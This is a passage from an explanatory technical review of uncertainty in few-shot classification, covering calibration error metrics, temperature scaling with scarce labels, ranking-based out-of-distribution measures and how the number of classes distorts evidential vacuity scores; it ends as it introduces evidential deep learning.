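# Uncertainty in few-shot classification: how weighting the evidence changes calibration and out-of-distribution detection

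## Why do few labelled examples make a classifier's confidence unreliable?

In few-shot classification, a machine-learning classifier must learn to recognise new classes from very few labelled examples, often one or five of each. The problem arises where labels are rare or expensive, as in diagnosing rare diseases from medical images. The classifier predicts a class and gives a probability that the prediction is right. Users need that probability to decide whether to accept the prediction or ask a person, but it is often wrong. One group of methods tries to correct it by having the classifier output an amount of evidence for each class and then adjusting the weight of that evidence. How much these methods can help depends on the cause of the error.

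The standard form of few-shot classification is the N-way K-shot task, which has N classes and K labelled examples of each. These labelled examples form the support set. Researchers test the classifier on the query set, which contains other examples of the same classes. In a 5-way 1-shot task, the classifier gets five labelled images, for example one for each of five bird species, and must assign every query to one of those species. One task this small is weak evidence about a method, so researchers draw hundreds or thousands of tasks at random and average the results. Each task, with its own support and query sets, is called an episode.

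Five images are too few to train a large network from scratch, so researchers commonly reuse one trained on other data. *Efficient Few-Shot Learning for Edge AI via Knowledge Distillation on MobileViT* (2026) describes this method in three steps. Researchers first train a backbone, a network that turns an input into a list of numbers called features, on a large dataset that excludes the classes of the task. They then usually freeze the backbone and fit a small classifier to the features of the support set. Finally, they run the queries through both. The simplest small classifier averages the support features of each class and picks the class whose average is nearest to the query's features. In *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026), for instance, the classifier's only input is the 384 numbers that represent each image. Newer work uses the same method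 with different backbones. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) puts small classifiers on frozen encoders and tests them on eleven image datasets with 1 to 16 examples per class.

Confidence is the probability that a classifier gives to the class it predicts. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, here in percentage points. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the most widely deployed way to correct a trained network's calibration. This method divides all the classifier's raw outputs by one number, the temperature, before they become probabilities. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. Accuracy doesn't change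 because the classes keep the same ranking. Finding the right temperature requires labelled examples that the classifier has not trained on.

Calibration concerns inputs that belong to one of the N classes. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input belongs to none of them, or comes from a different source than the data the classifier was built for. The standard task assumes there are no such inputs, but a deployed classifier will receive them. Its probabilities must still add up to one over the N classes, so the bird classifier labels a photograph of a bicycle as some species of bird.

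Low confidence can also have two different causes. Some inputs are ambiguous. About 51 people labelled each small photograph in the CIFAR-10H dataset, and they disagreed on some of them; more training images would not settle what those photographs show. This ambiguity in the data is usually called aleatoric uncertainty. Other inputs are uncertain only because the classifier has had too few examples to locate its classes. Snell and Zemel (2020), in *Bayesian Few-Shot Classification with One-vs-Each Pólya-Gamma Augmented Gaussian Processes*, call this model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, and attribute it directly to the shortage of labels. More examples reduce epistemic uncertainty, but a single confidence figure does not separate it from ambiguity in the data.

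### Two classes on a line

A small example shows how having few labels produces over-confidence. Suppose the backbone outputs one number per input, and within each of two equally common classes that number varies around the class mean with variance 1. The support set gives estimated means of −1 and +1, and the backbone's output for a query is +1, equal to the second estimate.

If $d_{\text{far}}$ and $d_{\text{near}}$ are the distances from the query to the two estimated means, and $v$ is the variance the classifier assumes around each, the probability of the nearer class is

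$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\frac{d_{\text{far}}^2 - d_{\text{near}}^2}{2v}\right)}$$

Here $d_{\text{far}} = 2$ and $d_{\text{near}} = 0$, so the fraction inside the exponential is $2/v$. A classifier that treats the estimated means as exact uses $v = 1$, which gives a confidence of 0.88.

But the means are estimates. The average of K examples varies around the true mean with variance 1/K, and a new member of the class varies around the true mean with variance 1. These errors are independent, so a new member varies around the *estimated* mean with variance 1 + 1/K, assuming all positions of the mean were equally likely before the examples came in. With one example per class, the variance is 2 and the probability falls to 0.73. With five, the variance is 1.2 and the probability is 0.84. As K grows, the probability approaches 0.88, and the remaining 12% is ambiguity because the classes overlap.

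A classifier that treats its one-shot means as exact is over-confident by 15 percentage points on this query. The error in the odds is larger when the classes look well separated. With estimated means at −2 and +2 and a query at +2, treating the means as exact gives an error probability of about 1 in 3,000, while accounting for their uncertainty with K = 1 gives 1 in 56.

In this example the correction is just a temperature of 1 + 1/K, which requires no further labels. That works only because the example fixes the variance in advance and gives both classes the same number of examples. *Shallow Bayesian Meta Learning for Real-World Few-Shot Recognition* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) tested the same idea on real features, comparing a classifier that uses single best estimates of each class's mean and spread with one that averages over all plausible values. With a small four-layer backbone,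 averaging cut ECE from 8.03 to 4.32 with one example per class and from 5.27 to 2.92 with five. With a much deeper backbone, it cut ECE only from 31.17 to 30.68 with one example and from 17.37 to 15.86 with five. These values are close to the classifier's error rates of 32.17% and 15.72%, as they would be if it were almost certain about every query. Estimation error in the class means and spreads does cause over-confidence, but correcting for it under a convenient model of the features can leave most of the problem in place.

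The example also shows why calibration does not solve the problem of OOD inputs. If the query is moved to +10, far from anything in either class, the careless classifier gives the second class a probability of almost 1, and the careful one gives it more than 0.9999 even with K = 1. The formula only compares the two distances, so it makes no difference that both are huge. Snell and Zemel tested for this weakness by mixing queries from five foreign classes into 5-way 5-shot episodes. To detect those queries, they used the largest output before normalisation instead of the probability.

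### Odd examples, uneven tasks, new classes

The variance of 1/K describes an average over many possible support sets, but a user has only one, and it may be unrepresentative. In the example on the line, suppose the true means are −1 and +1, and the only labelled example of the second class falls at +3. The boundary between the classes moves from 0 to +1, and the classifier gets half of the second class wrong. With four more examples of that class averaging +1, the boundary moves only to 0.2, and the error rate for the class is 21%, compared with 16% with exact means.

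Accuracy on real images can also depend heavily on which examples are labelled. In *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021) searched ordinary benchmark tasks for the support images that most reduced accuracy. In one 5-way 1-shot task, a random choice of images gave 73.5% accuracy. Replacing the single snail image with another lowered this to 53.8%, and then replacing the red pepper image lowered it to 37%. After the search had gone through all five classes, accuracy was 2.9%, compared with 20% for guessing. The images were unaltered, and the researchers argue that they are realistic, not outliers or labelling mistakes. A deliberate search for the worst case exaggerates the effect of a random draw, but the worst case improved slowly as examples were added. For the nearest-mean classifier on the same dataset, the lowest accuracy they found was 5%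 with one example per class, 18% with five and 27% with ten, while average accuracy rose from 64% to 80% to 83%.

Tasks also differ in difficulty, even when the labelled examples are representative. Five breeds of dog are harder to tell apart than a dog, a bus and three kinds of fruit. Fu, Cao and Wu (2022), in *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition*, plotted the accuracy of a single method on 500 5-way 1-shot episodes from *mini*-ImageNet, a 100-class photograph benchmark. Mean accuracy was 68.96%, with a 95% interval from 68.07% to 69.85%, but the worst episode was 37.33% and the best was close to 100%. The interval describes the average of 500 episodes and, as they point out, most users can run only one. It implies a standard deviation between episodes of about 10 points. Some of that spread is noise from small query sets. With 15 queries per class, a common choice, chance alone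 would give a standard deviation of about 5 points, which accounts for only around a quarter of the variance.

A classifier that assigned 69% confidence to every answer in every episode would look almost perfectly calibrated over the whole experiment. Because of this spread, though, it would be over-confident by 32 points in the worst episode and under-confident by about as much in the best.

The classes are new to the backbone as well. In the usual set-up, as *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?* (2026) defines it, the base classes used for training and the novel classes used for testing do not overlap. The backbone learned features that separate the base classes, but these may not separate the novel classes equally well, and a novel class may not scatter as tightly around its mean. The example on the line assumed a variance of 1, which a support set can hardly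 check, because one example gives no information about spread and five give little. When Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate mean and spread to each class from five examples without a prior, accuracy on a 5-way task was 34.45%. A simple hand-set prior raised it to 71.40%.

If a new class scatters more widely than the classifier assumes, its confidence will be too high, and if the class scatters less, too low. Ao (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, argues that research has concentrated on over-confidence and that existing fixes often make under-confident predictions worse. Few-shot classifiers can be severely under-confident. On the deeper backbone, Zhang and colleagues measured an ECE of 55.68 for SimpleShot, a nearest-mean classifier that gets 80.33% of 5-shot queries right. Over-confidence can account for at most 19.67 of those points, the gap between SimpleShot's accuracy and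 complete certainty on every query, so at least 36 must come from confidence below accuracy. The same arithmetic shows that a linear classifier trained on the support features of a similar deep backbone was also mostly under-confident.

### No labels left for a temperature

Temperature scaling can in principle correct both overconfidence and underconfidence, but finding out which one applies takes labelled data. A 5-way 5-shot task has 25 labels, and the classifier has already used them all.

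The support set can't be reused to calibrate the classifier's confidence. With one example per class (K = 1), each class mean is the example itself, so a nearest-mean classifier gets every support image right at distance zero. The best-fitting temperature is then as close to zero as the software allows, which means total certainty. Holding out an example is also impossible, because its class would have none left. With K = 5 and five classes, one can leave out one example at a time, but at 80% accuracy the 25 resulting predictions estimate accuracy with a standard error of 8 percentage points, and each comes from a classifier with less data than the final one.

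When labelled examples are few, little data is left for calibration, as a November 2026 study illustrates. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) fine-tuned a text classifier with about 395 million parameters on questions with fixed answer options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. A language model had written and labelled the 2,818 training rows. The training program sets aside a tenth of the rows it receives and uses them to fit a separate calibration temperature for each type of question. With 5% of the rows, about four per answer option, it had 14 rows for fitting the temperatures.

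| Training rows | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 143 | 74.3 | 6.7 |
| 281 | 74.6 | 9.6 |
| 564 | 79.8 | 4.1 |
| 987 | 82.7 | 5.2 |
| 1,413 | 84.8 | 6.2 |
| 2,108 | 87.0 | 6.1 |
| 2,818 | 86.9 | 7.0 |

With more labelled examples, accuracy rises and then levels off, while ECE fluctuates and ends slightly higher than it began. The ECE pattern should not be attributed to the 14 items, because the smallest slice did not give the worst calibration, most sizes had a single training run, and the differences are about as large as those between repeated runs. No experiment varied only the slice. The table does rule out the assumption that calibration improves along with accuracy as labels are added.

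In the same study, confidence also changed with training length and label quality. Training on the 143 rows for 54 passes instead of 4 raised accuracy by 1.9 points, which could be due to chance, but raised ECE from 6.7 to 20.6. When Khan and Misri replaced a fifth of the labels in the full set with random wrong ones, the model went from over-confident by 6.6 points to under-confident by 12.3. The temperature slice also had wrong labels in that run, so the training and the temperature may each have contributed to the change.

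Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, left temperature scaling out of their experiments altogether, on the grounds that small datasets cannot spare a validation split large enough to fit it. Their "small" is generous by few-shot standards: 2,000 or 5,000 images in all, so at least 20 per class, and networks trained from scratch. They changed the training loss instead. Ordinary cross-entropy rewards a high probability for the correct class on each example separately. Their version divides that probability by the sum of the probabilities which the network gives to the same class across the whole batch:

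$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i} \log \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i)}{\sum_{j} p(y_i \mid x_j)}$$

where B is the number of examples in the batch. Raising the probability of a class on every input by the same factor now gains nothing, because the factor cancels.

On *mini*-ImageNet with 2,000 images, the new loss reduced ECE from 32.94 under cross-entropy to 23.82, and with 5,000 images from 23.00 to 13.24. It had the lowest ECE of six losses in five of six settings. It also improved OOD detection. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the chance that a random image of a house number got a higher uncertainty score than a random CIFAR-10 image rose from 88% to 95%. For images from the similar CIFAR-100 collection, the gain was about one point. These are solid improvements over cross-entropy, but an average gap of 24 points between confidence and accuracy is still very large. There was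 no temperature-scaled baseline, so it is unclear whether the new loss beats temperature scaling, which it was meant to make unnecessary.

The number of labels needed to restore calibration varies between datasets. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work by Li and Yang in which 50 labelled examples, twice the support set of a 5-way 5-shot task, recovered most of the lost calibration. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) recalibrated yes-or-no emotion classifiers with 25, 50 and 100 labels from each new dataset. On one dataset, about 50 random labels did nearly as well as the full set. On another, random samples often contained no positive cases, but 25 labels came close to the full result when the sample was certain to include both classes. On a third, more labels changed little, which suggests that a shortage of calibration data was not the problem.

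Some methods try to calibrate confidence without extra labels. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) addresses the case where a language model reads the few labelled examples in its prompt, and uses only those examples and the model's own outputs. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) sets the temperature of an adapted vision-language model so that its confidence matches what it was before adaptation. This requires the original model to be well calibrated on the new classes. The method doesn't carry over to a nearest-mean classifier, which can't make predictions for new classes until it gets its support set and so has no earlier confidence to match.

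The other option is to use labels from other classes. Zhang and colleagues fitted their temperatures on episodes from a separate set of validation classes, which reduced SimpleShot's ECE from 55.68 to 1.80. One temperature can therefore remove nearly all of the average error when many labelled classes from the same source are available, though single tasks can still have large errors. It is less clear how well such a temperature transfers to different data. In *T-CIL* (2025), networks learned 100 or 200 image classes in ten successive batches, and a temperature fitted on the newest batch alone calibrated poorly on all the classes together. That is a harsher test than moving between similar episodes, because the network had just trained on the newest classes and had partly forgotten the older ones. But a user whose images come from a new hospital or camera may not have similar episodes on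 which to fit a temperature.

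## How are calibration and out-of-distribution detection measured on few-shot tasks?

Average ECE can be as low as SimpleShot's 1.80 even when errors in single tasks are large, depending on how researchers group the predictions before comparing confidence with accuracy. OOD detection needs other measures, which depend only on the order of the scores. These measures have their own problems when an episode contains a few dozen queries.

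### Sorting predictions into bins

To compute ECE, researchers sort the predictions by confidence into M bins, usually of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here n is the number of predictions, $n_m$ the number in bin m, $\text{acc}_m$ the fraction of those that are correct and $\text{conf}_m$ their mean confidence. The formula uses only the probability of the predicted class. Multiplying the result by 100 gives percentage points.

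Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine predictions about pictures of cats, dogs and toads. With five equal bins, all nine fall into the upper three:

| Bin | Confidences | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.51 (wrong), 0.58 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.63 (wrong), 0.64, 0.70, 0.78 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
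| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.83, 0.85, 0.92 (wrong) | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

Weighting the gaps by 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9 gives an ECE of 0.104. A reliability diagram plots the same table, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Here the top bin lies below the diagonal, which means the classifier is over-confident in that bin, and the middle bin lies slightly above it. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises placing each point at the bin's mean confidence, because the bin's centre is misleading when the predictions cluster towards one end.

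Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin, 0.2 in this example. It suits users who need confidence to be reliable at every level, but with little data it mostly reflects the bin with the fewest predictions. With ten bins instead of five, the wrong prediction at 0.92 is alone in its bin and MCE rises to 0.92. ECE also rises, to 0.18 if the prediction at exactly 0.70 goes into the lower of two neighbouring bins and to 0.24 if it goes into the upper one. With a single bin for all nine predictions, ECE is 0.05. Splitting a bin never lowers ECE, because over- and under-confidence that cancelled out inside the bin now count separately.

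An ECE is hard to interpret without knowing the number of bins. Zhang and colleagues used 20. *Gaussian Process Meta Few-shot Classifier Learning via Linear Discriminant Laplace Approximation* (2021) also gives 20 as its example, and averages the result over five runs. Other work uses 10 or 15.

MCE can be high when ECE is low. *Accelerating Convergence in Bayesian Few-Shot Classification* (Ke, Cao and Zhou, 2024) compared methods on 3,000 random test tasks. A nearest-mean classifier trained on one set of handwritten characters and tested on another had an ECE of 0.010 and an MCE of 0.243. Because ECE weights each bin's gap by its share of the predictions, the bin with the 0.243 gap can have held no more than about 4% of them.

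A low ECE doesn't mean a classifier is useful either. In Pavlovic's example, seven of ten pictures are cats, and a model that always answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero. In a 5-way episode with equal numbers of queries per class, a classifier can reach zero by giving every class a probability of 0.2 and guessing.

### Gaps that arise by chance

The absolute value in the formula makes ECE too high on small samples, because chance errors above and below the true accuracy add up instead of canceling. Suppose a bin holds five predictions at 0.8 confidence from a perfectly calibrated classifier, so each has a 0.8 probability of being right. Four correct answers give a gap of zero, which happens 41% of the time. Five correct (33%) or three correct (20%) give a gap of 0.2, and two or fewer give a larger one. The expected gap is 0.13, although the classifier has no calibration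 error.

For larger bins the expected chance gap is close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_m}}$$

where p is the true accuracy in the bin. It shrinks with the square root of the number of predictions. *Tiny models from tiny data* (2024) describes the usual test on *mini*-ImageNet as 600 episodes with 15 queries for each of five classes, so one episode has 75 queries. If these spread evenly over five bins with confidences of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, a perfectly calibrated classifier has an expected ECE of about 9 points in a single episode. If researchers put all 45,000 predictions from the 600 episodes into the same five bins, the figure falls to about 0.4 points.

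Lane's review of 82 calibration metrics lists this dependence on sample size among seven drawbacks of ECE, since it makes results from test sets of different sizes hard to compare. The review concludes that no single metric is best, but it recommends bins with equal numbers of predictions, which produce less bias than bins of equal width. For testing whether a classifier is miscalibrated, Lane prefers a de-biased version of ECE that subtracts an estimate of the chance gap, because the ordinary version rejects too many well-calibrated classifiers. Even the better binned estimators need at least 500 predictions to detect a calibration error of 10% reliably, and 10,000 to detect one of 2%, far more than the 75 queries in one episode.

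For small samples, Lane recommends reporting the root Brier score next to a binned measure. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. It needs no bins, and its value stays consistent as the sample grows. But it combines calibration with accuracy, so a more accurate classifier can get a better (lower) score without being better calibrated. If each answer is scored only as right or wrong, calibrated predictions at 0.8 confidence have a root Brier score of 0.40, and calibrated predictions at 0.95 have one of 0.22.

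Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, dispense with bins in another way. For right-or-wrong outcomes, their method divides the predictions into five parts. On four of them it fits a function that maps stated confidence to the probability of being right. On the fifth, it uses that function only to decide whether each confidence is too low or too high. The estimate is the average of

$$s_i\,(y_i - c_i)$$

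where $c_i$ is the confidence, $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $s_i$ is +1 if the fitted function lies above the confidence and −1 if it lies below. Each part takes its turn as the fifth. If the classifier is calibrated, $y_i - c_i$ averages zero whichever sign the function assigns, so chance gaps no longer add up. If the classifier is miscalibrated, a wrong sign lowers the estimate. On average, then, the method errs on the low side, whereas binned ECE tends to err on the high side. (Setting negative results to zero, as Berta and colleagues do, restores a little upward bias for nearly calibrated models.)

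Their recommended fitting method applies temperature scaling, then a correction made of small decision trees. They tested it on the predictions of 344 real classifiers of tabular data, after replacing the labels with random ones drawn from a known calibration curve so they knew the true error. On two-class problems, most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same points, as binned ECE does, overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials. V-ECE and its variants did so in 13% to 34%, and the default version recovered a median of 84% of the true error. On problems with more classes, V-ECE, which uses all the probabilities in this setting, was the most accurate of the five methods tested and recovered a median of 72% of the directly comparable error.

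The advantage is smaller for few-shot work than these numbers suggest. Class labels have no fixed meaning across episodes, since the first class may be a finch in one and a bus in the next. Researchers can therefore sensibly combine only the confidence in the predicted class and whether the prediction was right, which is a two-outcome problem. On two-outcome problems, ECE with equally filled bins was statistically indistinguishable from the default V-ECE. The smallest test set in the benchmark had 915 predictions, twelve times as many as a standard episode, so the results don't show that V-ECE works on single episodes. Unlike ordinary ECE, V-ECE does split the error into over-confidence and under-confidence, which need opposite corrections.

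### One pool or many episodes?

Combining the predictions of all episodes before binning removes most of the chance gap, but it can also cancel out real calibration errors. Suppose a classifier's confidence is 0.6 on every query, while its accuracy is 0.8 in half of the episodes and 0.4 in the other half. Pooled accuracy is 0.6, which equals the confidence, so pooled ECE is 0. If each episode has enough queries to make chance negligible, ECE is 0.2 in every episode and therefore on average. Pooled ECE is useful to someone who will use the classifier on a long series of tasks and cares about the total number of errors. For someone with one task, the average over episodes is more relevant, because the classifier will be either over-confident or under-confident by 20 points on that task, and they can't tell which.

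Real episodes differ less than this, but they still vary considerably. In the episodes of Fu, Cao and Wu, a classifier whose confidence was always 69%, the mean accuracy, would look calibrated when all episodes are pooled, but its average ECE per episode would be about 8 points if accuracies follow a bell curve. Some of this error is due to chance. With 75 queries per episode, the same classifier would still have an average ECE of about 4 points if its true accuracy were exactly 69% in every episode.

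An average episode ECE therefore needs a baseline. Researchers can compute one by adapting the resampling method that Lane describes for estimating a metric's uncertainty. They keep the confidences, redraw each outcome as right with probability equal to its confidence, recompute ECE, and repeat. The mean of the recomputed values is the ECE a perfectly calibrated classifier would get on the same queries, so only the excess over this mean is evidence of miscalibration.

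Adding queries to an episode shrinks its chance gap, but adding more episodes doesn't. *Constrained Few-Shot Learning* (2022), which concerns text classification, argues that small query sets hide how a support set performs across the whole dataset, so it tests each support set on all the test data. The *mini*-ImageNet benchmark has 600 images per class, so a 5-way 5-shot episode could have 2,975 queries instead of 75. With the same five bins as before, the chance gap would fall from about 9 points to 1.4.

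Researchers have had little reason to do this while accuracy was the main result. *Tiny models from tiny data* treats each episode as Q independent trials with a success rate of its own. Under that model, the variance of average accuracy over P episodes is

$$\frac{1}{P}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{\overline{a(1-a)}}{Q}\right)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of true accuracy between episodes and the bar denotes the average of a(1 − a) over them. Since the second term is only about a quarter of the total in Fu and colleagues' experiment at 75 queries, unlimited queries would shrink the standard error of mean accuracy by only about 15%. A test designed to measure average accuracy efficiently will thus have many episodes with few queries each, which is the worst design for measuring calibration within an episode.

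The formula also shows that pooled predictions carry less information than the same number of independent ones, because queries from one episode share a support set. With the same figures, 45,000 pooled predictions estimate average accuracy about as precisely as 12,500 independent ones. Error bars for pooled ECE should therefore come from resampling whole episodes.

Papers don't always make clear whether they average ECE over episodes or pool the queries from all episodes first. Linghu, Lou and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Evidential Learning for Few-Shot Classification*, write that they average ECE over all test episodes, but one of their 1-shot results is an ECE of 0.11 points at 48% accuracy. If every query in an episode of 75 had a confidence of 48% and a 48% chance of being right, the gap between confidence and accuracy would still average between 4 and 5 points. The published value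 therefore looks pooled, as do the lowest values in Ke and colleagues' comparison, about 0.5 points over 3,000 tasks. Such results show good calibration over the whole series of tasks but give little information about calibration within each one.

### Measures that depend only on order

A classifier that must reject OOD inputs needs a score that is higher for them than for queries from its own classes. The score can be one minus the confidence or some other measure of uncertainty. A user picks a threshold and rejects every input that scores above it. The right threshold depends on the application, so researchers usually judge the score by how well it ranks OOD inputs above the others.

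For example, three foreign inputs and three known ones might rank, from most to least uncertain, as foreign, known, foreign, foreign, known, known.

- AUROC is the share of foreign–known pairs in which the foreign input has the higher uncertainty, with ties counting half. Here that is 7 of 9 pairs, or 0.78. It equals the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of foreign inputs caught against the share of known inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold moves.
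- AUPR is the area under a curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are foreign, and recall is the share of foreign inputs that the threshold flags. Researchers usually compute the area as average precision, the mean of the precision at each foreign input in the list: (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3, or 0.81.
- FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the foreign inputs. Catching all three here means flagging one of the three known inputs, so the rate is 0.33. Lower is better, and random scores give about 0.95.

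These definitions treat foreign inputs as the positive group, but many papers treat known inputs as positive and measure how reliably the classifier accepts them. For the same list, that convention leaves AUROC at 0.78 but changes average precision to 0.87 and FPR95 to 0.67. Average precision and FPR95 are therefore comparable only between results that use the same positive group. FPR95 is also unstable in a single episode. To accept 95% of 75 known queries, the threshold must admit 72, so it depends on the few queries with the most extreme scores.

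The same measures also apply within the known classes, where they test whether wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones.

ECE depends on the size of the confidence scores, whereas AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 depend only on their order. A classifier that is right 60% of the time and assigns every prediction a confidence of 0.6 has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC for separating correct predictions from mistakes is 0.5, which is chance level. Another classifier with the same accuracy might assign 0.99 when it is right and 0.98 when it is wrong. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its ECE is 0.39. Rescaling its scores while keeping their order could fix the calibration without changing any of the ranking measures. A method can therefore improve ECE without changing OOD detection, or improve OOD detection without changing ECE.

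Temperature scaling mostly preserves the order of inputs by confidence, but with more than two classes it can change that order. Suppose one query has probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49 for its two leading classes and almost nothing for the other three, and another has 0.45 for one class and about 0.14 for each of the rest. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. This raises the first query's confidence to 0.51 and the second's to 0.73, so the second now ranks higher. Such reorderings cause the small changes in AUROC after temperature scaling.

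Pooling queries across episodes can also change AUROC. Suppose the known queries have an uncertainty of 0.1 and the foreign queries 0.3 in one episode, and 0.4 and 0.6 in another. AUROC is 1 in each episode but 0.75 when they are pooled, because the foreign queries of the first episode rank below the known queries of the second. The pooled value is the relevant one for a user who will apply the same threshold to every task. The average over episodes is more appropriate if the user can set a new threshold for each task, though this requires labelled examples.

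### What AUPR is worth at chance level

Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the mixture of inputs. For AUPR, the chance level is roughly the share of positives, because a threshold on random scores flags positives and negatives in proportion to their numbers. When researchers use AUPR to separate correct from wrong answers and count correct answers as positive, the chance level is roughly the model's accuracy. With random scores, a model that is right 85% of the time gets an AUPR of about 0.85, and one that is right 70% of the time gets about 0.70.

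This dependence on accuracy can reverse a comparison. A method with 80% accuracy and an AUPR of 0.90 has covered half the distance from chance to a perfect score, while one with 60% accuracy and an AUPR of 0.88 has covered 70% of it. When a new training method raises both accuracy and AUPR, the gain in AUPR may come entirely from accuracy, so AUROC or a chance-corrected AUPR is needed to check whether the uncertainty estimates also improved.

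In OOD detection, the experimenter chooses the share of positives (foreign inputs), and this share affects precision. If a threshold catches 80% of foreign inputs and wrongly flags 10% of known ones, its precision is 0.89 when the two groups are equal in size, but 0.47 when there are nine known inputs for every foreign one.

On small samples the chance level of average precision is higher than the share of positives. To see by how much, put n items, r of them positive, in random order. Average precision is the sum, over every position k that holds a positive, of the precision among the first k items, divided by r. Position k holds a positive with probability r/n. If it does, each of the k − 1 items before it is positive with probability (r − 1)/(n − 1), so the expected precision at that position is

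$$\frac{1}{k}\left(1 + (k-1)\,\frac{r-1}{n-1}\right)$$

Multiplying by r/n, adding up over all n positions and dividing by r gives

$$E[\text{AP}] = \frac{H_n}{n} + \frac{r-1}{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{H_n}{n}\right)$$

where $H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$ is the n-th harmonic number. The excess arises because precision counts only at positions that hold a positive, and each of those positives contributes to its own precision. With 5 foreign and 5 known items the chance level is 0.61 instead of 0.50. With 25 of each it is 0.54, and with 75 of each 0.52. An average precision of 0.60, averaged over episodes with ten items each, would mean that the score does no better than random. Pooled over thousands of queries in equal numbers, the same value would be a real if modest success.

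### Vacuity and the number of classes

Several methods for OOD detection use vacuity, which is the number of classes N divided by the Dirichlet strength S. S is usually the total evidence plus one for each class. Vacuity can therefore change with N even when the input and the network stay the same.

McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, found this error in published evaluations of language models. The models answered multiple-choice questions and produced evidence for each option. Science questions from one collection served as known inputs, and those from another as OOD inputs. Nearly all questions in both had four options. McNamara trained a model with 8 billion parameters, kept its predictions fixed and changed only the number of classes in the scoring, adding classes with zero evidence:

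| Classes for known questions | Classes for OOD questions | AUROC | AUPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 0.581 | 0.346 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.851 | 0.853 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.926 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.581 | 0.346 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.581 | 0.346 |

Giving the OOD questions their own fifth class made a detector that was barely better than chance look strong. The AUPR of 0.346 was also near chance, because known questions counted as positive and made up about 30% of the total.

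The arithmetic is simple. A question with a strength of 40 has a vacuity of 4/40, or 0.10, with four classes. With a fifth class that adds one to the strength, it has 5/41, or 0.12. If the known and OOD questions had almost the same vacuities to begin with, raising one group by a fifth is enough to lift most of it above the other. Adding m empty classes to both groups changes every vacuity u to

$$u' = \frac{u\,(N+m)}{N + m\,u}$$

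which always increases with u. The order of the inputs stays the same, and so do AUROC and AUPR.

McNamara found this mismatch in the code of three published projects, which set the number of classes to five for these questions although 99.5% of them have four options. When McNamara reran one project's code with the setting corrected, AUROC on the easier science questions fell from 0.855 to 0.546 for standard evidential training, and from 0.961 to 0.596 for a variant that limits surplus evidence. On mathematics questions, which differ much more from the training data, AUROC for standard training fell only from 0.951 to 0.918. Vacuity did detect a large change of subject, but the error had made a small change look almost as detectable.

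The new results cast doubt on McNamara's argument that comparisons between methods within each paper remain valid because the setting was the same for all of them. On the mathematics questions, the variant beats standard training by 0.979 to 0.951 when the OOD questions have five classes, but loses by 0.865 to 0.918 when the in-distribution and OOD questions both have four. Each method was trained only once, so the true order is uncertain, but a mismatch applied equally to both methods was enough to reverse the measured order. Dividing an uncertainty score by its maximum for the given number of classes does not reliably fix the problem. In the published code, the extra class also received real evidence from the model, and the mismatch raised AUROC for a normalised score by up to 0.311.

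The usual few-shot test avoids this error, because the same N-way classifier scores the known and the foreign queries. It returns when researchers compare or combine tasks of different sizes. With one unit of strength per class from the prior and total evidence E, vacuity is

$$u = \frac{N}{N+E} = \frac{1}{1 + E/N}$$

so it depends on the evidence per class. A query with 20 units of evidence has a vacuity of 0.20 in a 5-way task and 0.33 in a 10-way task. To get below a threshold of 0.25, it needs more than 15 units in the 5-way task and more than 30 in the 10-way one. A clear query draws most of its evidence from a single class, and doubling the number of alternatives gives no reason for that evidence to double. Higher average vacuity in 10-way episodes is thus no sign that the classifier knows less about their queries, and a threshold chosen on 5-way tasks will reject too many known inputs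 in 10-way ones. AUROC for vacuity is meaningful within 5-way episodes and within 10-way episodes, but a pool of both partly ranks the queries by the size of their task.

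## How does an evidential classifier turn its outputs into evidence and uncertainty?

Vacuity depends on evidence, which an evidential classifier gets from a trained network. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced the method, which changes the last step of an ordinary classifier and the loss that trains it.

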